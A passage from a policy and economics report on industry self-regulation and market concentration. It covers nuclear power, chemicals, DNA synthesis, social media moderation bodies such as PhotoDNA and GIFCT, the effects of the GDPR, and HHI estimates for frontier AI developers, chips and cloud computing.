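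It is harder to judge whether the codes have prevented any harm. Nobody can count any attacks that screening has stopped, and a criminal who expects to be screened may never place an order.

### Are small groups better at regulating themselves?

Loke lists a small field or industry among the conditions that make self-governance more likely, and Mancur Olson's theory of collective action predicts the same. The three industries roughly fit this pattern, though they also differed in other ways. Nuclear power, with few utilities, had the strictest institution, and the chemical industry, with hundreds of firms, had a weak one.

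| | Nuclear power | Chemicals, before 2005 | Synthetic DNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies taking part | All 26 utilities (2010) | About 130 of 1,500 (1990) | Makers with most of the market |
| Competition among them | Little | Strong | Strong |
| Who checked | Inspectors, many from other utilities | Each company itself, with voluntary peer review from 1996 | Each company screened its own orders |
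| Cost of neglect | Higher premiums, peer pressure, possible closure | Very little | Possible loss of large customers |
| Measured effect | Safer plants, but no comparison group | No fall in pollution, perhaps fewer accidents | None |

An industry with fewer sites is cheaper to inspect. INPO spent about $1.5 million a year for each of its 66 sites. Responsible Care's members owned about 1,000 plants, so inspecting them as thoroughly would have cost around $1.5 billion a year. Many chemical plants are simpler than a reactor and would need less, but even a tenth of that sum would have exceeded INPO's whole budget.

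Before 1979, the nuclear utilities were already a small group with similar plants, but they had barely cooperated. Hollywood's eight leading companies were an even smaller group, and they repeatedly broke their own Code until they could keep films without its seal out of the best theatres. A small group may find it easier to agree on a rule and notice who breaks it, but its members still need a reason to follow it.

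Nuclear utilities had several reasons to follow their industry's safety rules. The NRC could close their plants, and their insurer charged more for poorly run ones. Another serious accident might have ended nuclear power in the United States, whereas the public could hardly do without chemicals. Utilities could also share what they knew about safety without helping a competitor, because most of them had none. King and Lenox thought the NRC's power was essential, and suggested that an industry's rules may need to be backed by penalties from informed outsiders. King later put penalties first among the conditions for effective self-regulation, ahead of impartial checks.

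Offshore oil drilling, by comparison, had no equivalent of INPO, even though its accidents could also damage every company. The American Petroleum Institute, its trade association, spent years resisting a federal rule that would have required every operator to have a full safety management system, although many of the same companies already worked under such systems in the North Sea. After the Deepwater Horizon well blew out in 2010, the National Commission recommended an industry safety institute but warned that oil would be harder to organise than nuclear power. Oil companies varied more in size and type, used less uniform technology and might not want competitors' inspectors to see it. They would also want assurances that cooperating on safety would not expose them to antitrust claims. But the National Commission pointed out that the federal government, which controls drilling on the outer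 continental shelf, could make membership of a safety institute a condition of access.

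## Social media, 2006 to 2026

Online platforms check uploads against lists of forbidden images, much as DNA makers check orders against known pathogens. The practice began with pictures of child sexual abuse. On 27 June 2006, Microsoft, AOL, EarthLink, United Online and Yahoo set up the Technology Coalition within the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American charity that handles reports of such material. The companies pledged a total of $1 million (Microsoft, 2006).

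The timing may have been political, since Congress was considering whether to make internet companies keep records of what people did online. Business Recorder's *US firms commit cash and know-how to protect children online* (2006) described the coalition as an apparent attempt to sap momentum from the hearings. That would fit Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett's model, in which firms restrain themselves to avoid a law, though the companies surely also wanted the material off their services.

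### Which companies were dominant, and when

The five founders sold internet access, email and web portals. None of them ran MySpace, the leading social network. In mid-2006 MySpace had 79.97 per cent of visits to American social networking sites and Facebook had 7.58 per cent. These figures, which TechNewsWorld took from the measurement firm Hitwise, give an HHI of about 6,470.

Nielsen//NetRatings (2006) counted visitors instead of visits and included a wider range of sites, such as Blogger and YouTube. In April 2006 MySpace had 38.4 million American visitors and Blogger had 18.5 million. If we treat the ten largest sites as the whole market, MySpace had 29 per cent of their combined visitor count and the HHI was about 1,500. The market looks fairly competitive by this count but close to a monopoly by the count of visits.

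Facebook had overtaken MySpace by September 2009, with 58.59 per cent of visits, according to Hitwise figures that Solis quotes in *The Great Social Divide*. Nothing suggests that a safety rule contributed to the change.

Facebook's dominance also depends on how the market is defined. In data the FTC filed in its lawsuit, Facebook averaged 92 per cent of the time Americans spent on social media apps between September 2012 and December 2020 (Bloomberg Law, *U.S. Antitrust Cops Unveil Data Backing Facebook Monopoly Case*, 2021). The FTC compared Facebook with apps such as Snapchat, Google+ and MeWe, but left out YouTube and TikTok. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia included both, which reduced Meta's share to about 30 per cent. With TikTok but not YouTube, Meta's share was 54 per cent in 2025, down from 58 per cent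 in 2022.

The judge preferred time spent to number of users because most people use several free apps, so counting users would make every app look about the same size. He acknowledged that time spent overstates the importance of video apps.

| Institution | Start | Who set it up | Leading social media company around then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology Coalition | 2006 | Five internet companies | MySpace, 80% of visits |
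| PhotoDNA | 2009 | Microsoft and Dartmouth College | Facebook, 59% of visits |
| EU hate-speech code | 2016 | European Commission, Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter, YouTube | Facebook, 92% of time by the FTC's count |
| Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) | 2017 | Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter, YouTube | Same |
| Oversight Board | 2020 | Facebook | Same |
| Digital Trust and Safety Partnership | 2021 | Companies including Facebook, Google, Reddit and Discord | Meta, 58% of time in 2022, counting TikTok but not YouTube |

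The last four institutions all came after a few companies had grown very large, but governments had asked for two of them. The European Commission negotiated the hate-speech code with the companies, which promised to review most valid complaints within 24 hours. They met that deadline for 40 per cent of complaints in the Commission's first test, late in 2016, and for 90 per cent by 2020, but for 64 per cent in 2022. GIFCT began in June 2017, two weeks after the British and French leaders proposed making platforms legally liable if they failed to remove terrorist material.

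Facebook created the Oversight Board to review its decisions about users' posts, and put $130 million into a trust to pay for it. The board's rulings on individual posts bind the company, but its advice on general policy does not. Rivals paid nothing for the board and lost nothing by ignoring it, so it can't have raised their costs. The board is easier to explain as an attempt to make one very powerful company's decisions look legitimate.

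The Digital Trust and Safety Partnership resembles the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. Its commitments describe how a company should organise its safety work but set no limits on harm. Its assessments are more thorough for larger and riskier companies, so they cost small members less.

### How shared fingerprints work

Microsoft and Hany Farid, a computer scientist then at Dartmouth College, developed PhotoDNA to recognise copies of known abuse images. The software calculates a hash, a list of numbers that describes a picture.

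A small change to a picture changes its PhotoDNA hash only slightly. An ordinary hash, the kind programmers use to check that a download is intact, changes completely if one pixel changes, so an offender could defeat it by resaving the file. PhotoDNA shrinks the image to a standard size, removes the colour, divides it into a grid and measures how sharply the brightness changes in each part. These measurements form the hash. A platform then calculates how far an upload's hash is from each one on its list, and treats any distance below a chosen threshold as a match.

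Suppose that a fingerprint had only four numbers (PhotoDNA uses 144) and a known image had the fingerprint (12, 200, 45, 90). A resaved copy might give (13, 198, 45, 92). The distance between them is

√(1² + 2² + 0² + 2²) = 3.

An unrelated holiday photograph with the fingerprint (150, 20, 80, 10) would be at a distance of about 243. A threshold of 20 would flag the copy but not the photograph. A higher threshold would flag copies that had been altered more heavily, but also more unrelated pictures.

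The founders of the Technology Coalition planned a similar scheme in 2006. NCMEC would collect known images of child sexual abuse and calculate a signature for each, and every company would scan for those signatures, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Internet Firms to Step Up Child-Porn Fight [USA]*. Companies can share signatures without sharing the images themselves, which would be a crime.

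Small platforms gain the most from sharing lists of known illegal images. Finding and verifying the images takes far more work than checking uploads against a finished list. If a shared list contains 100,000 images and a small forum's moderators have found 50 of them, the list lets the forum block 2,000 times as many. A large platform that had already found 60,000 on its own would increase its coverage by about two thirds.

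False alarms are also easier for a small site to handle. If one innocent picture in ten million produced a match, a forum with 100,000 uploads a day would have one false alarm every 100 days, which one moderator could check. A platform with a billion uploads a day would have 100 a day.

As with DNA orders, sharing also keeps small sites from becoming a refuge for people whom others turn away. By July 2026 the coalition had more than 60 member companies, according to NCMEC (2026). Microsoft lets qualifying organisations use PhotoDNA free of charge. This gives other companies, including competitors, an expensive input and so lowers their costs rather than raising them. But the fingerprints only find images that somebody has already identified, so a small site still needs people to deal with new material, which generative AI can produce in quantity.

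### Content cartels

In December 2016 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube agreed to share digital fingerprints of terrorist images and videos, and the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) later took over the database. Terrorist material is harder to define than child abuse images, which are illegal almost everywhere and usually easy to recognise. The same terrorist footage can appear in propaganda, a news report and an archive of war crimes.

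Douek (2020), in *The Rise of Content Cartels*, warned that "unaccountable content cartels" could come to decide the limits of online debate, and that this would be as much of a problem as an unaccountable monopoly. If a video vanishes from several sites at once, the person who posted it can't tell whether several companies reviewed it or one company did and the others copied its decision. Outsiders also can't easily check the shared database for mistakes.

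Jotwell's review of the essay treats the issue as a trade-off between centralised and distributed moderation. Suppose, for illustration, that five platforms judge videos separately and each is wrong 10 per cent of the time. Under a fully shared system, one decision, right or wrong, applies to all five.

| | Five separate decisions | One shared decision |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a lawful video disappears from every platform | 0.1⁵ = 0.001% | 10% |
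| Chance that a harmful video survives on at least one | 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41% | 10% |

Sharing removal decisions among platforms takes down three-quarters of the harmful videos that would otherwise have stayed up on at least one platform, but makes a lawful video 10,000 times as likely to be removed from all of them. Platforms seldom mistake lawful pictures for child abuse images, so sharing removal decisions in that area is nearly all gain. They make such mistakes more often with political violence, where Douek's objection is much stronger.

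GIFCT usually replies that a match doesn't remove anything automatically and that each member decides what to do under its own rules. This moves the system away from the extreme case in the table. But a platform with two moderators will probably delete whatever matches, so the members that benefit most from the list are also the least able to judge matches independently.

A second reply is that some events move too fast for any one company to contain. When a gunman murdered ten people in Buffalo, New York, in May 2022, Twitch stopped his livestream within two minutes. Kramer (2022) explains in *The terrorism database big platforms rely on* that stopping one stream does little about the copies on other platforms. Competition would not solve this problem and could make it worse by adding places where copies can spread. Lakier, in *The Limits of Antimonopoly Law*, also doubts that competition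 law can repair the online public sphere.

Douek would keep cooperation but calls for transparency and accountability, which would matter most when GIFCT's database expands. The database at first covered mainly groups on a United Nations sanctions list, and in 2021 the forum extended it to attackers' manifestos and some other material. Each addition had an obvious justification, but later ones may not. Hollywood's Production Code, for example, expanded from sex and crime to films that might offend foreign governments. GIFCT does not seem to have expanded its database in that way, though it would be hard to tell because the database is closed.

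### Facebook asks for rules

Section 230, part of a 1996 American law, protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. In August 2017 senators proposed an exception for sites that knowingly help sex traffickers. The Internet Association, a trade body whose members included Facebook and Google, first opposed the bill but endorsed it that November, after senators narrowed its wording. Facebook's chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, also publicly supported it. The bill became law in April 2018.

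Start-up groups and civil liberties organisations had continued to object. The legal risk was harder for small sites to bear, and it led Craigslist, the classified advertising site, to shut its personal ads in March 2018. Less than six weeks later, Facebook announced a dating service.

The timing only weakly supports the idea that Facebook backed the law to raise its rivals' costs. Facebook first opposed the bill through its trade association, which a company trying to burden its competitors would not have done. It changed its position after the bill had become less dangerous to it, and only days after its lawyer had testified to Congress about Russian interference in the 2016 election. Facebook needed friends in Congress, and the threat of harsher regulation explains the reversal better than competition with Craigslist does. The dating service must have taken much longer than six weeks to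 plan, so its timing proves little either way.

In March 2019 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, went further and asked for regulation in a *Washington Post* article. He wanted rules on harmful content, elections, privacy and moving data between services, and said that companies like his had too much power over speech. The article appeared two weeks after a gunman broadcast his attack on mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, on Facebook, and while the FTC was investigating how the company handled personal data.

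Zuckerberg seems to have had more than one motive for his proposals. He asked other countries to adopt privacy laws like the European Union's. A single standard would have saved a global company money, as a uniform boiler code did for manufacturers who sold in many states. Such laws also favoured Facebook over smaller competitors, at least briefly. But he proposed data portability too, which would help rivals by making it easier for people to leave Facebook. In 2021 he suggested to Congress that platforms should keep their legal protection only if they had adequate systems for removing unlawful content, with the standard depending on a platform's size. Adjusting the standard for size would have spared small rivals, which an entrenchment strategy is supposed to hurt, but it would also have made the proposal easier to pass, so it isn't strong evidence of good intentions.

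For Facebook's competitors, the effects of such rules once they are law matter more than what Facebook wanted. Economists have studied these effects mainly through the European privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

### Website suppliers after the GDPR

The GDPR, which took effect on 25 May 2018, limits how companies can use personal data and allows fines of up to 4 per cent of worldwide revenue. Most websites rely on outside vendors to sell advertising, count visitors or supply video, and many of these vendors collect data about the visitors.

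Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg's *Privacy & market concentration* (2022) recorded which vendors more than 27,000 popular websites used. Their software opened each homepage 14 times between 23 May and 3 December 2018, through a connection that appeared to be in France, and logged every outside company the browser contacted. They defined a vendor's market share as its share of all the links between websites and vendors.

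| | Just before the GDPR | One week after | End of 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average vendors per site | 14.5 | 12.6 | 14.9 |
| HHI, all vendors | 146 | 171 | 146 |
| HHI, advertising | 348 | 436 | 367 |
| HHI, audience measurement | 4,116 | 4,355 | 4,093 |
| HHI, social media tools | 4,251 | 4,412 | 4,103 |

The overall HHI is very low because it combines many different lines of business and sites use several vendors at once, so its changes are more informative than its level. When a site that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor dropped one of them, it kept Google 98.9 per cent of the time. Without Google and Facebook, the overall HHI would have fallen slightly, from 46 to 43.

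The usual explanation for such a shift is that large firms can better afford the fixed costs of compliance. Johnson and colleagues found instead that websites cut the number of vendors they used and kept the best known, because they were liable for what their vendors did with data. Concentration rose by the same 25 points on sites with and without a consent tool, so requests for visitors' consent did not cause the increase.

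By the end of the year most of the effect had gone, except in advertising. Small vendors may have recovered, but websites may simply have stopped worrying about enforcement, since regulators fined nobody in this industry until late 2020. Johnson and colleagues trust their short-run results more than the later ones. They had only one scan from before the law and no suitable comparison group, since many non-European sites also had European visitors. But three-quarters of the fall in vendors happened within a few days of the deadline, and it is hard to think of another cause.

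### Apps that disappeared

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. It concluded that the GDPR caused about a third of available apps to leave and cut launches of new apps by 47.2 per cent. The number of new apps that went on to reach 10,000 installations fell almost as much, so the missing apps included ones that people would have used. The paper estimated that, in the long run, consumers would lose about a third of the value they got from apps, without counting the benefits of greater privacy.

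The study discovered new apps through Google's suggestions of similar ones, and found only 44 per cent of apps in the quarter they launched. Apps launched near the end of the study had less time to be found, so launches would have appeared to fall even if they had not. The study therefore compared only apps found within the same number of quarters after launch.

Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that Google had removed many of the apps. Google announced in December 2017 that apps would have to meet newer technical standards, and in 2018 it carried out the first large purge of outdated apps in its app store's ten-year history. The store lost 116,654 apps on one day in March 2018, almost two months before the GDPR took effect. Apple's store, which had been removing old apps all along, lost about a tenth of its apps in the quarters after the law took effect, but it had been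 shrinking at a similar rate before then.

The Oxford criticism seriously weakens the claim about exits. The fall in new apps is more credible, because Janßen and colleagues found that launches also roughly halved in Apple's store, which Google's purge can't explain. However, launches began falling in 2017. Janßen and colleagues attribute this to developers anticipating the law, but a maturing market could also explain it.

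They also surveyed 650 German app developers in 2019. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the GDPR's requirements, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The survey missed developers who had left the business. It is good evidence that the law had some effect, but it doesn't confirm that a third of all apps disappeared because of it.

### Can privacy rules stand in for safety rules?

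The website study is the more useful guide to safety rules, because any rule that makes customers responsible for their suppliers' conduct could push them towards well-known suppliers. A bank choosing an AI model or a hospital choosing software might favour a well-known supplier for the same reason. The app study's general lesson is that a legal duty with a fixed cost can deter products whose success nobody could have predicted.

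The GDPR studies probably overstate how much a well-designed safety rule would harm small firms. The GDPR reduced firms' revenue as well as raising their costs, because it restricted the data that advertisers pay for. In the German survey, 38 per cent of developers who relied on advertising reported lower revenue. A duty to remove child abuse images barely reduces a legitimate business's revenue, and sharing image fingerprints reduces the cost of complying. The GDPR also applied to firms of almost every size, whereas the EU's later law on online content, the Digital Services Act, puts its heaviest duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

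They also provide little evidence about motive. American technology companies had lobbied to weaken the GDPR before it passed, and Google and Facebook gained market share from it even though they had not wanted it.

### Fact-checking and the change of government

Facebook began paying independent organisations to fact-check posts in December 2016, after critics blamed it for spreading false stories during the presidential election. On 7 January 2025, less than two weeks before Donald Trump returned to office, Meta announced that it would end the programme in the United States. It replaced the fact-checkers with notes written by users, a system that X, formerly Twitter, already had. Meta also loosened its rules on what people could say about immigration and gender.

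Zuckerberg said that the fact-checkers had been too politically biased and that Meta's systems had removed too much legitimate speech. He may well have believed this, but the timing suggests that politics mattered. Trump had threatened him with prison during the campaign, and when a reporter asked whether Meta was responding to such threats, Trump said "Probably." Meta's market share had changed by only a few points since 2022, too little to explain a sudden reversal. The company weakened a norm when the government stopped wanting it, as the threat-of-regulation explanation predicts.

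Meta kept fact-checking outside the United States, where government positions had not changed, and said its automated systems would focus on terrorism, child exploitation, drugs, fraud and scams. The norms that survived were those backed by law or broad consensus.

In 2019 the World Federation of Advertisers set up the Global Alliance for Responsible Media to help brands avoid appearing beside harmful content. X sued in August 2024, alleging an illegal boycott, and the federation closed the alliance within days, saying it lacked the money to continue. Douek had worried about cartels that nobody could hold to account, but here a platform used cartel law to shut down a body that had been reducing its advertising.

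The older institutions were still growing in 2026. GIFCT (2026) reported 44 member companies that November, with Meta chairing its operating board. In October, it had used its emergency procedure for attackers' footage after violence in Kuching, Malaysia (GIFCT, *Incident Response*, 2026). The FTC was still trying to revive its antitrust case against Meta (MediaPost, *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta*, 2026).

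Meanwhile, governments had turned many of the voluntary norms into law. On 20 January 2025 the European Commission brought a revised hate-speech code under the Digital Services Act. Signing the code is still voluntary, but independent auditors now check whether the largest platforms that sign it keep their commitments. Britain's Online Safety Act covers services of every size, with lighter duties for smaller ones. Several small British forums closed or announced that they would, saying that volunteers could not handle the legal risk. These cases are anecdotal, but they are more direct evidence of how safety rules affect small platforms than the privacy studies are.

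In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. The requirement took effect in May 2026 and has no exemption for small platforms. Meta supported the bill in the same year it gave up fact-checking.

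## How concentrated frontier AI is, and since when

The market for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, is as hard to define as the market for social media was. The evidence also starts late, because few laboratories could build such models before ChatGPT's launch, but there was hardly a market to measure. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, took its first $1 billion from Microsoft in 2019 and began selling access to GPT-3 in June 2020. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts its 2022 revenue at only $28 million, including the month after ChatGPT's launch.

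### Counting developers

The main economic analysis of this market is *Concentrating Intelligence*, by Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra. Its first draft, in September 2023, described OpenAI's GPT-4 as having a clear lead. Korinek and Vipra (2024) report that by November 2024, 16 developers had models that ranked above the original GPT-4 on a leaderboard where users compare answers. GPT-4 was 20 months old by then, so passing it didn't put a developer at the frontier. But the leading models were also close together, and users would have preferred the top-ranked model to the fourth-ranked one only 57.7 per cent of the time.

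The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, reports in *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) that the number of companies developing language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026. The number offering the best performance available at some price rose from two to eight over three years, and developers typically held such a position for only a few months. The OECD still calls the market "highly oligopolistic".

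Counting models can make a market look much more competitive than it is. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, gives an HHI of about 490 for the developers of frontier models in 2025, equivalent to some 20 firms of equal size. That index is based on how many models each developer released, so a model that hardly anyone uses counts as much as one that powers ChatGPT.

### Following the money

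At the end of 2023, OpenAI had 39 per cent of spending on generative AI, Microsoft 30 per cent and Google 7 per cent, according to the estimates that Korinek and Vipra use. Those shares alone give

39² + 30² + 7² = 1,521 + 900 + 49 = 2,470.

But Microsoft's products ran on OpenAI's models. Treating the two as one supplier raises the index by 2 × 39 × 30 = 2,340 points, to 4,810.

Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found a similar starting level and then a steady fall. The HHI for model services was 4,558 in early 2023, 3,215 a year later and 2,086 in early 2026, while OpenAI's share dropped from 65 to 34 per cent. Du calls the latest figure "moderately concentrated" based on the old threshold of 2,500 for a highly concentrated market, but it is above the current threshold of 1,800.

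Surveys of business customers differ on which company leads. Menlo Ventures (2025), a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, estimated that OpenAI's share of business use fell from 50 per cent at the end of 2023 to 25 per cent in mid-2025. Anthropic had 32 per cent, Google 20, Meta 9 and the Chinese developer DeepSeek 1, which gives an HHI of at least 2,131. A later survey by a16z, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI, gave OpenAI about 56 per cent of business spending, which would add 3,136 points to the HHI by itself. Each firm's survey ranked the company it had invested in first, but some of the gap may be genuine, because Menlo measured use and a16z measured spending.

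Payment records are less open to that suspicion. Ramp, which manages business expenses, found that 34.4 per cent of its customers paid Anthropic in April 2026 and 32.3 per cent paid OpenAI, according to Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026). These percentages can't be used to calculate an HHI because many businesses pay both companies.

Revenue gives a clearer picture of 2026. By the end of July, Anthropic was earning at an annual rate of $65 billion and OpenAI at more than $40 billion, in a generative AI market worth about $175 billion (You and Bye). Their shares were about 37 and 23 per cent, which add roughly 1,900 points to the HHI. The remaining 40 per cent would add almost nothing if it were spread over many tiny firms and 1,600 points if one firm had it all, so the HHI was between about 1,900 and 3,500.

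That estimate is fragile. When customers buy through a cloud company, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue and OpenAI counts only its cut. If comparable accounting reduced Anthropic's figure to $50 billion, the lower bound would be about 1,340, well under the threshold. But the $175 billion includes many products built on these models. You and Bye found no company besides the two leaders that mainly develops models and has revenue of even $1 billion a year.

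### Tokens and dollars

Akimitsu argues that models are the least concentrated part of the AI industry. He bases this on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives programmers access to many companies' models. For July 2026, he calculated an HHI of 1,149 there, measured in tokens, the fragments of text by which developers charge for their models. The largest developer had 19 per cent of tokens.

Measured concentration depends on whether usage is counted in tokens or dollars. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) also used OpenRouter's data, and found that the HHI for developers fell from 1,509 to 1,117 in tokens but rose by 72 per cent in dollars. Suppose customers send 90 million tokens of routine work to a cheap model at $0.30 per million and 10 million tokens of difficult work to an expensive one at $10 per million. The cheap model handles 90 per cent of the tokens but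 earns only $27 of the $127 in revenue, or 21 per cent.

OpenRouter also attracts customers who want to switch between models, and its data leave out what businesses buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. Its token figures are good evidence that alternatives exist, but they don't help much in judging which companies can afford to build the next model.

### Computing power

Computing power is a more direct measure of who can train a frontier model. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, estimates how much computing power each of five leading developers was using in December 2025, in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip.

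| Developer | H100 equivalents | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 28.4% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 25.8% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 19.4% |
| Meta | 996,000 | 16.3% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 10.0% |

If these five are the whole market, the HHI is about 2,220. But Epoch AI estimates that roughly 16 million H100 equivalents were running worldwide. The five have only 38 per cent of that total and contribute about 325 points to the HHI. The higher figure is closer to the truth, because much of the remaining computing power runs advertising systems and other software that doesn't compete with frontier models. The estimates for Google and Meta are especially rough, because both companies divide their chips among many uses.

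| Date | What the HHI measures | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | Model services (Du) | 4,558 |
| End of 2023 | Spending, OpenAI and Microsoft separate | At least 2,470 |
| End of 2023 | Spending, OpenAI and Microsoft together | At least 4,810 |
| Mid-2025 | Business use (Menlo Ventures) | At least 2,131 |
| December 2025 | Computing power, five developers only | About 2,220 |
| Early 2026 | Model services (Du) | 2,086 |
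| July 2026 | Tokens on OpenRouter (Akimitsu) | 1,149 |
| Mid-2026 | Revenue | About 1,900 to 3,500 |

### Why size is an advantage

Korinek and Vipra argue that the AI market tends towards concentration because models are expensive to train but cheap to run. If a model costs $1 billion to train and $1 to run for each unit of work, a developer that sells a billion units has an average cost of $2 per unit, while one that sells 100 million has an average cost of $11. The same model can also write code, edit text and plan holidays, so a developer can spread the training cost over many industries.

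That fixed cost has been rising fast. Korinek and Vipra cite estimates that the computing power used to train leading models grew about fourfold a year over 15 years, and that spending on it roughly tripled each year. Researchers prefer employers with enough computing power for cutting-edge work, so they tend to gather at the same companies. Large technology companies also have private data, which has become more valuable as websites have blocked the programs that collect text for training.

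Long contracts for computing power may strengthen the leaders further. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) describes a scenario in which OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20 per cent of the world's AI computing power and quadruple it every year while the world total triples. Their share would reach 36 per cent after two years and 84 per cent after five. Epoch AI calls this a naive illustration and doubts that such growth can last unless AI transforms the economy.

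The OECD warns that companies with cloud services or popular software can bundle AI with them and make it harder for customers to leave, and that dominant firms could influence regulation in their favour.

### Why rivals keep appearing

Falling prices are the clearest sign of competition. The OECD's quality-adjusted price index for language models fell by nearly 80 per cent between January 2024 and April 2026. Korinek and Vipra noted in 2024 that prices barely covered the cost of running the models. Such low prices are good for customers, but they mean a developer can't recover its training costs without investors or another business to support it. Price competition could therefore lead to a more concentrated market.

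Du found that prices of the cheapest class of models halved about every 1.1 years, while prices of flagship models followed no steady downward trend.

Training a model to a given level of capability has also become cheaper. Du compares OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which cost an estimated $340 million to train, with DeepSeek-V3, which cost $5.4 million, and attributes the 63-fold gap to better design. The comparison overstates the savings, since the models were not equally large or capable, and such estimates usually leave out the experiments before the final training run. Still, DeepSeek showed that a newcomer could build a useful model for far less than the leaders were spending.

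Many newcomers publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported that by July 2026 Chinese open-weight models held the top five places on OpenRouter by weekly tokens. American export controls have not stopped this. Fortune (2026) reported that Meituan, a Chinese food-delivery company, said it had trained a very large model entirely on Chinese-made processors.

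Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model in October 2026 was six or seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. Korinek and Vipra describe Meta's decision to give away its Llama models as the choice of a latecomer that could not yet compete at the frontier. Publishing a model wins users quickly, but it brings in little money directly. Epoch AI found that China's six leading AI firms earned about 10 per cent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

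American businesses have been slow to switch to open-weight and Chinese models. The share of Ramp's AI-buying customers that paid for services offering these models rose from 4.5 per cent in January 2026 to 6.1 per cent in July, according to Fortune. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* found no visible effect on the number of businesses paying OpenAI or Anthropic. So far, open-weight models seem to limit what the leading labs can charge for ordinary work much more than they reduce those labs' revenue.

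A rich entrant can also reach the frontier directly. Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and within 17 months its model ranked third on the leaderboard that Korinek and Vipra used. But xAI, now part of SpaceX, has since agreed to rent one of its largest data centres to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year, apparently because it could not find enough customers for all its computing power.

### Chips, cloud computing and ownership

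Frontier developers are less concentrated than their suppliers. The OECD puts Nvidia's share of the 2023 market for graphics processors, the chips that do most AI work, at 90 per cent. Akimitsu puts a single firm's share of AI accelerators in 2025 at about 86 per cent, which would make the HHI at least 7,396. The two figures cover slightly different products, so the lower 2025 figure may not reflect a real decline.

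Concentration is at least as high in some of the steps needed to make the chips. In Akimitsu's figures for 2025, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC did 90 per cent of the advanced packaging that joins processors to memory, which gives an HHI of 8,100. The Dutch company ASML was the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Akimitsu's evidence for ASML's monopoly includes work from 2021, so the monopoly predates the market for chatbots.

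Cloud computing is less concentrated. Amazon, Microsoft and Google had 63 per cent of the market in 2025, and its HHI was 1,410. But these figures may understate how concentrated AI computing is. Epoch AI estimates that those three companies, with Meta and Oracle, owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024.

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the computing power they use. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Microsoft had also invested nearly $14 billion in OpenAI by late 2024, and Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent company, had invested in Anthropic.

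An ordinary HHI does not account for these links. In Menlo Ventures' figures for 2025, treating Google and Anthropic as one company would add 2 × 32 × 20 = 1,280 points and raise the index to about 3,400. This is an upper limit, because a minority stake gives Google much less than full control. But Google still gains when Anthropic wins customers, which weakens its reason to compete hard for them.

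Cloud companies have sometimes absorbed a developer without buying it. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the co-founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI and paid the company $650 million for a licence. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google with Character.ai.

Competition authorities noticed these links early. Korinek and Vipra report that the FTC raised concerns about control of data, staff and computing power in June 2023, and in January 2024 opened an inquiry into the partnerships of Microsoft, Amazon and Google with OpenAI and Anthropic. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority proposed principles for the market in September 2023, and the American, British and European authorities issued a joint statement on the same risks in July 2024. The OECD thought in 2024 that it was too early to say how competition would develop. Its June 2026 report describes companies competing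 for the lead in models, but lasting concentration in chips and cloud computing.

### When each layer became concentrated

Chipmaking was the first to be highly concentrated, by 2021 at least in its most advanced steps, and AI processors were close to a monopoly by 2023. This is the most secure finding, because no plausible change in the market definition would bring the HHI near 1,800.

The market for frontier models was highly concentrated almost as soon as it existed, in early 2023. GPT-4's technical lead, OpenAI's share of spending and Du's index all support this. The ability to build such models was probably concentrated earlier, since few laboratories had it, but there are no market shares from those years to confirm this. Safety commitments that developers made before 2023 therefore came before sales were concentrated, though perhaps not before research was.

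Concentration in models then fell until at least 2025. Since then, use has continued to spread, while revenue has become concentrated at Anthropic and OpenAI. Measured by revenue, the market was probably highly concentrated in mid-2026, but different accounting could reverse that conclusion. Cloud computing was an oligopoly throughout, though its HHI was below the threshold in 2025. Cloud companies' ownership of AI chips became more concentrated between 2024 and 2025.

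## Frontier AI commitments, 2016 to 2025

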